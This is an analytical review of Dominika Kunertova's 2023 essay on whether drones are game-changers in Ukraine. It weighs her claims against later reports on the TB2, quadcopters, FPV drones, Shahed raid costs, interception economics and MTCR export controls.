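# Dominika Kunertova's 2023 essay on whether drones are game-changers in Ukraine

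## The essay, its author and its argument

Russia's war against Ukraine is the first large, high-intensity war in which both armies have used drones, or uncrewed aircraft, extensively. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, journalists have called one model after another a "game-changer". The security researcher Dominika Kunertova criticised that phrase in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on…* (2023). She did not deny that drones matter, but argued that "game-changing" has no clear meaning until somebody names the game, meaning the task or contest that the drone is supposed to change. A drone that does badly at bombing a defended front line can still be good at frightening people in a city, and a cheap scout drone that destroys nothing itself can make artillery much more accurate.

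The essay takes up eight pages (95 to 102) of volume 79, issue 2. It is dated 28 February 2023 online, a year and four days after the invasion began.

### The author

In 2023, Kunertova was a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. She had earlier been a director of Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age, a research project with NATO funding. She comes from Slovakia and has a doctorate in political science from the University of Montreal, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's profile *Dominika Kunertova*. According to the Belfer Center's *Dominika Kunertova*, her most recent research post is a 2025–2026 fellowship in that Harvard center's International Security Program. There she studies how governments deliberately use hype about technology as a tool of foreign policy, a subject close to her complaint in the 2023 essay. She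 is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Kunertova had made part of the argument on 19 October 2022 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Her article was about the Shahed-136, a long-range Iranian drone that flies one way and explodes on its target. (Russia calls its version Geran.) Two days earlier Russia had launched 43 of them at Kyiv, killing four civilians. Kunertova thought "gamechanger" an overstatement because the drones were slow, depended on Russian intelligence to find targets, and steered by civilian satellite navigation, which defenders can jam. Soldiers in armoured vehicles would still do most of the fighting and occupy the ground. But she added that being able to hit people and infrastructure hundreds of kilometres behind the lines in effect gave Russia a new front, and the 2023 essay developed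 from this concession.

### The argument

Kunertova calls drones "a necessary, but not sufficient, capability for achieving victory". She argues that they are not sufficient because loitering munitions do not help soldiers capture territory, and because the number of soldiers dying in firefights on both sides shows that people still do the central fighting. She gives much less support for calling drones necessary. She examines no army that lost because it lacked them, so "necessary" is best read as a judgement about how normal drones have become.

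She then distinguishes two roles for drones. A drone can extend air power, as a reusable aircraft that carries cameras or missiles over a distance. Or it can be ammunition, which an army expects to lose and therefore wants cheap and in bulk. This distinction explains a good deal about large drones and the Shahed. It fits awkwardly with the small scouting drone, whose military value she rates highest, because a scout is not ammunition and is flown by infantry and gunners rather than an air force.

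Her survey of the battlefield is mostly by weight. NATO sorts drones by maximum take-off weight into three classes:

- **Class I**, under 150 kg, runs from drones that fit in a backpack to the size of model aeroplanes. Most carry less than 10 kg. Quadcopters, the small four-rotor machines that hobbyists buy and that soldiers use for scouting or dropping grenades, belong here.
- **Class II**, from 150 to 600 kg, holds the "tactical" drones.
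- **Class III**, over 600 kg, holds the large armed and surveillance drones. Her main example is the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish armed drone the size of a small aeroplane, at about $2 million each.

Kunertova writes that the war in Ukraine has mainly shown the use of class I and III drones. She gives loitering munitions, single-use drones that can wait over an area before they strike, their own heading, which covers very different weapons. The American Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack and flies about 10 km, while the Shahed carries 50 kg of explosives for 2,000 km. She concedes in her only footnote that some analysts see the Shahed as closer to a propeller-driven cruise missile, because it does not loiter to hunt for a target. If they are right, part of her argument about drones is about cheap missiles. She also does not discuss the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a cheap machine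 that a pilot steers into its target through a live video feed. Both armies came to rely on it later in the war.

Kunertova is sceptical of large drones. They did well in Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia because nobody there could shoot them down. They need air superiority, which means enough control of the sky for one side to fly its missions without serious interference. She credits Azerbaijan's early air superiority for the success of its TB2 drones, which seemed to win the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war against Armenia. Neither side has had air superiority over Ukraine, where air defences and electronic countermeasures threaten any large, slow aircraft that is expensive to replace.

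Small drones operate in what the analysts Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco named the air littoral, the layer between the ground troops and the altitudes where bombers operate. The name is an analogy with the strip of sea along a coast, and Kunertova puts the layer's ceiling at about 3 km. A platoon with a quadcopter can now contest this airspace, which used to require aircraft and trained pilots. She expects the crowding to make low-flying ground-attack aircraft still more obsolete wherever air defences are dense. In her view, small drones matter most as scouts, more than for the grenade-dropping that fills the videos, because they let soldiers see the enemy without sending anyone forward and let artillery correct its fire within minutes.

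Kunertova calls this change evolutionary because drones already guided artillery, acted as decoys and carried out surveillance in the 1960s, though on a much smaller scale. Her test for a revolution is therefore whether the task is new. Military theorists who speak of a "revolution in military affairs" usually ask instead whether technology, doctrine and organisation together alter how armies fight. Under their test, an old task might count as revolutionary if every platoon now did it all day. She partly concedes this when she writes that small drones are "transforming" the lower airspace by their size and sheer number. Much of the disagreement over her verdict stems from her choice of test, which she does not defend.

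Kunertova never lists the "games" that drones might change, so a reader has to infer them from her judgements. She finds that large drones contribute little to offensive air operations, while small ones contribute a lot to the ground battle, mainly through the artillery. Against cities and power stations, the Shahed can serve its purpose even when defenders destroy most of an attack, because Moscow appears to care more about causing fear there than about losses. This last judgement is the best thing in the essay, because it shows how people could call the same raids both a military failure and a disaster. It also exposes a weakness. Kunertova says flatly that it would be an overstatement to call loitering munitions a gamechanger, but by her own reasoning she needs to specify which game she means. She does so only by implication, when she predicts that low-tech drones such as Iran's will not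 have "a major military impact on the war".

### What the argument rests on

Kunertova drew on a year of press and open-source reporting, studies by think tanks such as London's Royal United Services Institute, earlier conflicts (Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya, the 2019 strikes on Saudi oil facilities) and existing theory, including a 2022 article in which Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued that drones have not revolutionised war. She collected no dataset of her own. This was reasonable for an essay written during the fighting, but the reliability of her numbers depends on the reports she used. In October 2022 she attributed to Ukraine the claim that it had shot down more than 80 per cent of the drones in that week's attacks. The essay states the same share as fact, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, without mentioning that one of the belligerents had an interest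 in the figure.

### Exporters, public opinion and defences

Kunertova expected the war to promote drones to buyers and to raise the profile of Turkey and Iran as suppliers. Turkey was already selling to countries that could not easily buy from the United States or Israel. Iran had mainly supplied its own militias, but Russia had now become a customer too.

Later figures support Kunertova on Iran, with a qualification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reported Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) data in which the United States and Iran together account for 86 per cent of the world's military drone exports. The data cover 2022 to 2025, according to a Greek report, Δημητράτος (2026), in *ΗΠΑ και Ιράν ευθύνονται για το 86% των παγκόσμιων εξαγωγών στρατιωτικών drones*. Iran became one of the two largest exporters,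 but mostly by supplying Russia during the war. Kunertova described a wider "drone diplomacy", in which Tehran and Ankara use sales to broaden their ties. The evidence for Turkey is less direct. SIPRI (2026) put its share of all major arms exports, not only drones, at 1.8 per cent in 2021–25, up from 0.9 per cent in 2016–20.

She also thought that the war was making armed drones respectable. For two decades the public had associated them with targeted killings far from any declared battlefield, but now they were helping a country defend itself. Her example is Germany, which decided after years of dispute to arm the Heron drones it had from Israel. In *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries*, a companion piece, she called it the case that "sticks out the most". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the report she cites for the decision dates from 7 April 2022, six weeks into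 the invasion, which left little time to learn lessons from it. The Heron is also a large surveillance drone, a type she doubts is useful over a defended front. Germany may well have changed its mind about the morality of armed drones without reaching her military conclusion.

Kunertova argues that countermeasures have to cost less than the drones they stop. She suggests jammers and anti-aircraft guns that find their targets with compact radar and lasers. She does not suggest interceptor drones, which are built to bring down other drones.

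### Export controls and the missile regime

Kunertova's last policy conclusion is that export controls lag far behind developments on the battlefield. Her main example is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement through which 35 countries now try to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. She writes that its restrictions apply only to drones with a range of at least 300 km and a payload of at least 500 kg of explosives, and so do not cover most armed drones in Ukraine.

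This description of the regime is wrong, because those two thresholds define only Category I, the strictest part. The source she cites, Kimball (2020), *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, applies them to Category I and mentions that there are two categories. In the regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), a separate entry in Category II covers any complete drone that can fly 300 km, with no minimum payload. According to the MTCR's handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, lighter drones are included because chemical and biological weapons can weigh far less than nuclear ones. The annex defines "range" as the one-way distance on a full tank, regardless of the limits of the radio link. By Kunertova's figures, an Iranian Mohajer-6 stays up for 12 hours and reaches 200 km/h, so it would cover 1,200 km at half that speed.

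| Drone | Kunertova's figures | Place in the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | 2,000 km, 50 kg of explosives | Category II |
| Bayraktar TB2 | 300 km | Category II |
| Mohajer-6 | 12 hours in the air | Category II |
| Lancet, KUB-BLA, RAM II | up to 30 km, under 4 kg | outside both categories |
| Switchblade 300 | 10 km | outside both categories |

Her wider claim is partly right. Most individual armed drones in Ukraine are short-range models that the regime does not cover. It does cover the Shahed, but its controls are limited in other ways. Members should meet a Category I request with a "strong presumption to deny", but they judge Category II exports case by case, as BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, explains. Iran is also not a member, so a lower payload threshold would not have stopped any deliveries to Russia.

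Washington has since moved towards looser rules. It had already decided in 2020 to treat some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, and the Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) reported that an American official hoped to take the market from Turkey and China, and that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* considered even this too modest and called for "more radical reform".

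Civilian models followed in August 2026, when a Commerce Department rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, removed the licence requirement for most destinations for most drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km. The old time limit was 30 minutes. According to the law firm Steptoe, missile-technology controls still apply to any drone that can reach 300 km, regardless of payload. American regulators therefore still enforce the category that Kunertova left out.

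SIPRI's researchers share her assessment. In the 2026 yearbook chapter *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, they write that control frameworks are "already lagging behind" and that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

Kunertova pointed out that parts are harder to control than whole aircraft. Customs officers can check that goods match the declaration, but not who will end up using them. She noted that Iranian drones contained Chinese commercial components, and that the first Mohajer-6 to come down in Ukraine had an Austrian engine made for light aircraft. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) announced that China requires exporters to have a licence for certain drone engines, autopilots and other items from 18 November 2026. Some of those engines go into the Shaheds that Russia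 assembles at its Alabuga plant in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked Beijing, asked for strict enforcement and said that the rules still left out some critical components.

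## Reports from the battlefield: large drones, quadcopters and loitering munitions

Kunertova bases her advice on exports and defences on her view of which drones had worked in Ukraine, which she drew from reports of the first year's fighting. Later reports support most of what she wrote about large drones but less of what she wrote about small ones, mainly because she left out the weapon Ukraine now prefers for short-range strikes.

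### The Bayraktar TB2

The TB2 drone became famous early in the war, and Ukrainians wrote songs about it. Kunertova thought it was less useful against working air defences than its fame suggested.

The TB2 began the war well. Ukraine had 24 of them when the invasion started, according to *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn's 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security. She cites a tally by Oryx, an open-source website that tracks equipment losses, which credits them with 97 targets. These include 15 surface-to-air missile systems, ten helicopters, seven ships and five tanks. Pettyjohn suspects that hype and Turkish propaganda inflated the count.

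The drones did this damage while Russia was barely shooting at them. Russian commanders had restricted the use of anti-aircraft missiles for fear of hitting their own planes. About ten days into the war, they began to switch on their air defences and jammers, and Ukraine began losing TB2s. Ukrainian pilots started flying low and climbing only to strike, but Russia still shot down most of the fleet in March 2022. This is the best evidence for Kunertova's claim, because Ukraine was still flying the same aircraft against the same army.

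In *How the Drone War in Ukraine Is Transforming Conflict*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2024, Thompson credits the TB2 with penetrating Russian air defences in those first weeks. Pettyjohn says there was little air defence to penetrate. They agree about the TB2's decline, though Thompson thinks its sensors and range may keep it useful for gathering intelligence.

Russia's large drones did no better. Oryx credited the Orion and the Forpost-R with damaging at least 17 Ukrainian vehicles between them, but Russia rarely risked them on strikes after Ukraine shot down several. Lawfare quoted a Ukrainian air force pilot who put the chance that Russia would shoot down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone, at 90 per cent.

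The TB2 had one more success, at Snake Island in the Black Sea in May and June 2022. Ukrainian anti-ship missiles had pushed Russian warships away from the coast, which thinned the air defences over the island. TB2s then destroyed the island's short-range missile system, along with supply boats, a landing craft and a transport helicopter. Russia landed reinforcements anyway, and crewed Ukrainian aircraft took over most of the bombing before the Russians left on 30 June. The episode suggests a small amendment to Kunertova's rule, which is that a large drone does not need air superiority over a whole country if there is a gap in the defences over its target.

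Her verdict is also a little harsh on the TB2's performance in the first weeks. Pettyjohn calls it an important capability at that stage because it let Ukraine bomb Russian columns without risking pilots. At $2 million each, the fleet cost about $48 million. That can be worth spending on a weapon that works for only a few weeks if the capital might fall during that time.

### Azerbaijan in 2020 and the contest between hiding and finding

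Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia had made the TB2 an export success. Kunertova writes that the drones did so well "only because" Azerbaijan won air superiority early and its drones stayed out of range of Armenia's short- and medium-range air defences. She cites a 2020 study by Shaikh and Rumbaugh for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The word "only" is too strong. In *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) describe how Azerbaijan used bomb-dropping and single-use drones to destroy large numbers of Armenian anti-aircraft systems, as well as tanks and artillery. Armenia's drones could only scout. If this is right, drones helped to create the air superiority that then protected them. Large drones may still need a sky without working air defences, but another weapon need not clear it first.

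Kunertova relies on Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) for a general theory of when aircraft of any kind survive. They argue that sensors and missiles have improved so much since the 1960s that each side can probably hit any aircraft it can see. An early sign came in 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane that had relied on altitude for safety. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Israel lost fifty aircraft in three days.

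Both sides therefore have to find the enemy without letting the enemy find them. An attacking aircraft can hide by flying low, because radar beams do not follow the curve of the earth, and it can use jamming and decoys. The defender's radar has to emit signals to search the sky, and those signals give away its position. A good air defence therefore links many sensors and launchers so they can cover for one another. The side with the better crews, equipment and support wins this "hider-finder" competition. The theory adapts the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of land warfare, in which armies have survived modern firepower since the First World War through cover, dispersal and close cooperation between different arms.

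Calcara and colleagues use the theory to challenge three common beliefs about drones. They expect drones not to favour the attacker, because air defences and electronic warfare can stop them. They doubt that drones will make weak states the equals of strong ones, since drones need expensive support and trained people. They also expect close combat to continue, because troops on the ground can still hide. They tested these expectations on the wars in western Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, evidence from the same three wars shows that drones were effective only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents.

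On this theory, Azerbaijan in 2020 and Ukraine in the first ten days of the war are similar because the defender was either outclassed or paying little attention. The wars studied did not include Ukraine, so the TB2's later losses there were a new test of the theory, and they fit it.

It covers only large, long-endurance drones, however. A follow-up by Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023), *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, also covers only this class. The theory applies less to quadcopters, because detection matters less when an army can replace a drone by the next morning.

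### The TB2 and the *Moskva*

Kunertova gives two accounts of the sinking of the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. In her section on large drones, she lists the sinking as a well-known example of the TB2's military usefulness, citing a chapter she wrote with two colleagues. Three pages later, she writes that TB2s diverted the ship's air defences, clearing the way for Ukraine's Neptune anti-ship missiles. She gives no source for the second account.

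The two passages are consistent if "usefulness" includes acting as a decoy, but a reader of the first would think that a drone had sunk a cruiser. Pettyjohn attributes the sinking to anti-ship cruise missiles and, though she reviews the TB2's record in some detail, does not mention it playing a part. In her account, the missiles helped the TB2, because the threat they posed made the skies around Snake Island safer for it. This omission does not disprove the decoy story, but her account makes the sinking poor evidence for the TB2 as a strike weapon, and the claim of a diversion needs a better source than the essay provides.

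The second version would suit Kunertova's argument better, because she complains that the public sees the bombs drones drop but overlooks how drones help other weapons.

### Quadcopters as scouts

Kunertova's strongest claim for small drones is that they cut the time artillery takes to target and fire from about half an hour to three to five minutes.

The number comes from *Ukraine at War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022), a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) report based on fieldwork in Ukraine, but the report's finding is narrower. Ukrainian gun crews told Watling and Reynolds how fast *Russian* artillery responded. If a drone had found the target, accurate fire followed in three to five minutes. If the Russians had located the target by its radio signals, its sound or artillery-detecting radar, the fire took about half an hour and was inaccurate.

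The figures compare different ways of finding a target in the same months of 2022, so they do not show how quickly anybody fired before drones arrived. They also do not separate quadcopters from other drones. Pettyjohn reports that early in the war Russia's artillery units controlled most of its military drones, while the infantry had to make do with quadcopters. The drone that found the target may therefore often have been an Orlan-10, a fixed-wing military model costing around $100,000.

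The gap looks real. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* puts a Russian targeting cycle at three minutes when the system works and 30 minutes otherwise. Three minutes is near the physical limit, since a shell needs 75 seconds to reach a target 25 km away. But some of the speed that Kunertova attributes to small drones comes from software and good communications. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that Russian fire against their guns was fastest and most accurate when drones and radar were used together. On the Ukrainian side, Pettyjohn describes Kropyva, a mapping app that helps commanders match guns to targets. Crews using it have fired within 30 seconds of receiving a drone's coordinates.

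Kunertova's ranking of scouting above grenade-dropping has good support. A quadcopter can carry very little, and even Ukraine's eight-rotor R18 carries at most four grenades. The same drone can direct howitzers. By Watling and Reynolds' figures, Russia was firing about 20,000 large howitzer shells a day in mid-2022 and Ukraine about 6,000. Most of the artillery fire was unguided, so helping gunners correct their aim was worth far more than dropping a few grenades. Before the autumn 2022 offensive near Kharkiv, Ukrainian drone teams called "ochi" (eyes) listed ammunition stores, guns and command posts, which the artillery then attacked.

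Pettyjohn ranks the two tasks in the same order, and adds that with so many drones overhead, neither army can easily gather a large force or surprise the other. This effect may be more important than speed. When Ukraine attacked with armoured columns in the summer of 2023, its vehicles quickly drew artillery and anti-tank fire, often guided by drones.

Kunertova calls this change evolutionary because the task is an old one, and the field reports support that reason. Pettyjohn describes the quadcopter as doing the job of a human scout or artillery observer, but better, because it covers more ground and can see over obstacles. The scale of use is harder to call gradual, since by early 2024 no unit on either side would attempt an assault without at least one small drone.

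Quadcopters changed how both armies fought but gave neither a lasting lead. Ukraine soon lost its initial advantage. Between June and December 2022, four sensors supplied by the American company Edgesource detected 2,624 Ukrainian and only 284 Russian quadcopters made by the Chinese firm DJI. From October 2022 to March 2023, the counts were 3,901 Ukrainian and 3,817 Russian. Four sensors cover only a small part of the front, but other reports also describe Russia catching up.

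### Switchblade and Lancet

Kunertova says short-range loitering munitions make armoured vehicles and supply lines more vulnerable, but she thinks their value is limited. They cannot stay in the air for long, so somebody has to find a target for them first.

The American Switchblade 300 can loiter for about 15 minutes, and if it has found no target by then, it disarms itself and crashes. Pettyjohn reports that American special forces had found it effective against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Ukraine it performed poorly, and Russian jamming often triggered the disarming procedure. The TB2 also did much worse against an army capable of electronic warfare than it had against insurgents.

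The Russian Lancet-3 did better. By March 2023, a month after the essay appeared, Oryx had confirmed 54 Lancet hits on howitzers and rocket launchers and five on air-defence systems. The Lancet reportedly became Russia's preferred weapon against Ukrainian artillery later that year. Usually a separate scout drone found the gun before the crew launched the Lancet, which supports Kunertova's point about the need for good intelligence. But the Lancet's record counts against her remark that loitering munitions are not "militarily efficient", since a munition that costs about $35,000 and disables a howitzer is a sensible purchase. Ukrainians learned to stop many Lancets, though, with metal screens, nets and decoys.

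Her other objection is that these weapons do not let soldiers capture territory. Kunertova and Herzog (2024) make the same point about drones in general in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, and later reports mostly agree. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* notes that nearly every Ukrainian brigade has one or two drone battalions but still has three to five infantry battalions. Russia still takes ground with soldiers, now in teams of two to four and sometimes one at a time under a thermal blanket. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian assaults in which troops isolate and wear down a position but then still have to close in and clear it.

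In one reported exception, President Zelenskyy claimed in April 2026 that aerial and ground drones had captured a Russian position without any soldiers, according to Peterson in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*. The claim comes from one side in the war and concerns a single position, and the aerial drones did not act alone.

Even so, taking ground is a poor test of whether a weapon matters. Shells cannot occupy a trench either, yet in 2022 Russian artillery destroyed towns and so forced Ukraine to give them up. Drones can also deny ground that they cannot hold. Peterson describes a zone reaching at least 16 km from the line of contact in which drones attack anything that moves. The commander of one Ukrainian marine brigade said his infantry had to walk 25 km to their positions, which took three days to a week. Kunertova anticipated something like this when she wrote of "minefields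 in the air".

### FPV drones and their hit rates

Much of that danger now comes from FPV drones. In the first recorded Ukrainian attack with one, in July 2022, a pilot flew a racing drone through the doorway of a house. Ukraine began to use them against moving troops in early 2023, just as the essay came out, and by June Russian forces were regularly doing the same. Kunertova could hardly have foreseen that by late 2023 volunteers on the two sides would be making tens of thousands a month.

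One expert told Hoffman and colleagues that Russia had at least a four-to-one advantage in artillery, so Ukrainian soldiers strapped grenades to their scouting drones to try to make up for it. Kunertova and Herzog describe these armed drones as a commercial version of the loitering munition and price them from $400, while Hoffman and colleagues give $500. By comparison, a Switchblade 300 costs at least $6,000.

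FPV drones work alongside scout drones rather than replacing them. Pettyjohn describes "stacks" in which one drone watches from high up, a second confirms the target and an FPV drone attacks. Artillery may then finish off a vehicle that the FPV drone has only disabled. This arrangement makes Kunertova's two roles for drones harder to separate, because much the same hobby technology now supplies both the observer and the ammunition. It also weakens her ranking of scouting above attack. Scouting was plainly more important when small drones could only drop grenades, but Ukraine's military command now attributes most of the Russian casualties it claims to drone strikes.

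Published hit rates for FPV drones vary widely. The table lists each rate with the resulting cost per hit, assuming each drone costs $400 to $500.

| Source | Units | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunertova and Herzog | newly formed, with politically connected commanders | 10–15% | 7–10 | about $2,700–5,000 |
| Peterson | FPV units in one sector, February 2026 | 50–60% | about 2 | about $670–1,000 |
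| Kunertova and Herzog | special forces and intelligence services | 70–80% | 1–2 | about $500–710 |

By these figures, even the worst units spend less per hit than one Switchblade costs, which explains why both armies kept buying a weapon that often misses. But the figures exclude the cost of pilots, scouts and training. The explosive charge is also small, so a hit does not always destroy the target.

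Differences in pilots' skill surely explain part of the spread in hit rates. A pilot has to steer a fast machine by hand into a target's weak point, and only 60 to 70 per cent of students passed Ukraine's month-long course in 2023. But the figures are also uncertain. Kunertova and Herzog give no source for theirs. Pettyjohn writes in one place that FPV drones miss more often than not, and in another reports operators as saying that they hit half the time.

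Videos cannot settle the matter, because almost all of those the two armies publish show successful strikes, as Pettyjohn points out, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. She uses them as evidence that a type of drone has attacked a type of target, which is about as much as they can prove. They probably also make drones look more effective compared with artillery than they are, because an FPV drone films its own attack and a shell does not. Oryx's counts have a related weakness because they depend on what somebody recorded and posted.

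Interviews have a different problem, which is that outsiders often meet the good units. Watling and Reynolds make this point about American commentators who praised the Ukrainian army's skill after dealing mostly with a few excellent units. An elite drone team's hit rate is likewise weak evidence of how the average brigade performs.

Peterson's comparison with artillery needs the most care. In the sector he describes, artillery units had an "efficiency" of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, against 50 to 60 per cent for FPV units. If efficiency means hit rate, the gunners fired 67 to 200 shells for every hit. The figures come from a Ukrainian drone operator's online post, and Peterson does not explain how efficiency was calculated or whether drones lost to jamming counted as misses. The two weapons also do different jobs. Crews normally launch FPV drones at targets that a scout has already found, while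 gunners fire many of their shells to pin defenders down, which can work without hitting anyone.

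## Counts and costs: Shahed attacks, countermeasures and adaptation

Russia launches Shahed-type drones at cities and power stations knowing that Ukraine will bring most of them down. It accepts much larger losses in these long-range raids than the few hundred dollars wasted when an FPV drone misses. Kunertova gives the figures needed to work out whether the raids are worth the money, but does not do the calculation. She puts a Shahed-136 at roughly $20,000 and a standard cruise missile at $1 million. The drone carries 50 kg of explosives at 185 km/h, slow enough that Ukraine was intercepting more than 80 per cent.

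### What each arrival costs Russia

Suppose Russia launches 100 drones at Kunertova's price of $20,000 each, spending $2 million. If Ukraine stops 80, the 20 that arrive cost Russia $100,000 each. In general, the cost per arrival is the price of one drone divided by the share that gets through, so the last few percentage points of interception raise it the most. Raising the interception rate from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the cost per arrival, and going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it again.

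| Share stopped | Arrivals per 100 | Cost per arrival at $20,000 a drone | At $35,000 | At $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | $100,000 | $175,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | 10 | $200,000 | $350,000 | $2 million |
| 95% | 5 | $400,000 | $700,000 | $4 million |
| 98% | 2 | $1 million | $1.75 million | $10 million |

If a Shahed costs $20,000, Ukraine would have to stop 98 of every 100 before Russia spent as much for each drone that got through as for a cruise missile that always got through.

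But $20,000 is at the bottom of the range. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* lists early estimates of up to $80,000 and uses $35,000. According to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), Russia reportedly paid $200,000 for each drone it imported, and got the cost down to $35,000 only by building them itself. At the import price, if 80 per cent are stopped, each drone that gets through costs $1 million. Kunertova's description of the Shahed as cheap may therefore fit the later Russian-built version better than the Iranian one that was hitting Kyiv when she wrote.

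CSIS did the same calculation with Ukrainian air force data on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90 per cent failed to reach their targets, so each target struck cost Russia roughly $350,000, compared with about $1 million for the best-value missile, probably the Kh-22. But the Kh-22 carries around a tonne of explosives, so it costs about $1,000 per kilogram delivered, compared with about $7,000 for the Shahed. The Shahed is therefore cheaper for hitting many small or fragile targets, but not for demolishing a large one.

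### The power grid in October 2022

Kunertova writes that the 20 per cent of drones that got through, together with cruise missiles, destroyed one-third of Ukraine's electrical grid within a week. She cites no source for this claim. It resembles President Zelenskyy's statement on 18 October 2022 that Russia had destroyed 30 per cent of Ukraine's power stations since 10 October.

The grid includes lines and substations as well as power stations, so losing 30 per cent of the stations does not mean losing a third of the whole system. Zelenskyy was also appealing for air defences at the time, and it is unclear from "destroyed" how much engineers could repair. The damage was plainly severe, and Kunertova says four million people lost power. But her sentence cannot show how much of the damage the drones caused, because cruise missiles with far bigger warheads were hitting the same system that week.

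### Drone or cruise missile

In a footnote, Kunertova compares the Shahed to a cruise missile. The drone she describes flies to a fixed point, steering partly by its own motion sensors, so it cannot chase a moving vehicle. It also needs no video link to a pilot, so a defender can jam only its satellite navigation.

Later models are harder to classify as either drones or missiles. In *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (2026), the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann classed Russia's new jet-powered versions as low-cost cruise missiles, a third tier between the propeller drones and the expensive missiles. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Gerans with rear-looking cameras, meant to let a remote operator see an approaching interceptor and dodge it, which makes them more like drones than the 2022 model was. It is therefore safer to judge Kunertova's argument by the weapons' price, speed and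 numbers than by whether they are called drones or missiles.

### What the counts leave out

Almost every interception rate comes from the Ukrainian military, which wants both to show that its defences work and to stress the threat. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports a success and then asks for better defences against ballistic missiles. Outsiders can check wreckage and videos but cannot count launches.

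Russia's figures are even less useful because Moscow publishes only the number of drones it says it brought down, so nobody can calculate an interception rate. According to Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, Moscow claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026. Compilers also make mistakes, as in the same summary, which lists at least 194 Russian missiles downed by Ukraine out of at least 159 launched.

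Decoys distort interception rates. C4ISRNET (2026) reported in March that foam-and-plywood models made up about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks. If 33 of 100 drones were decoys and Ukraine stopped 90, including every decoy, it would have stopped only 57 of the 67 armed drones, or 85 per cent. Russia's cost per arrival would also fall, from $350,000 to about $235,000 plus the cost of the decoys. CSIS could not separate decoys from armed drones in its data, and warns that Russia may be getting better value than it estimated.

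Official counts do not treat decoys consistently. Ukraine's October 2026 total lists only Shahed types. The total for 22–28 November includes two decoy models, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Comparisons between the two periods are therefore rough.

Sources also differ in what they count as a "drone". *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) gives a daily figure about thirty times the average in the late-November count of long-range drones. The higher figure presumably includes short-range drones used at the front.

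None of these counts measures damage. A drone that gets through may hit a transformer or a field, and one that Ukraine shoots down may fall on a house. *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026) describes a blast near Kyiv that official channels blamed on a Russian drone but witnesses blamed on a Ukrainian air-defence rocket. Civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to United Nations figures in Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Ukraine reported better results against jet-powered drones that month than in September, though ballistic missiles and other weapons contributed to the rise in deaths.

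### What it costs to defend

Kunertova saw that the price of the defender's shot matters as much as the price of the drone. The 80 drones that Ukraine stops in the example above cost Russia $1.6 million. If Ukraine fires one NASAMS missile at each, at slightly over $1 million apiece by CSIS's figures, it spends more than $80 million. If it achieves the same interception rate with Ukrainian Sting interceptor drones, which Just Security prices at about $2,500 each, it spends $200,000, or $600,000 if each kill takes three attempts.

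A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, and its maker produced about 600 of the most advanced type in a year. Just Security reports that Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the 2025–26 winter.

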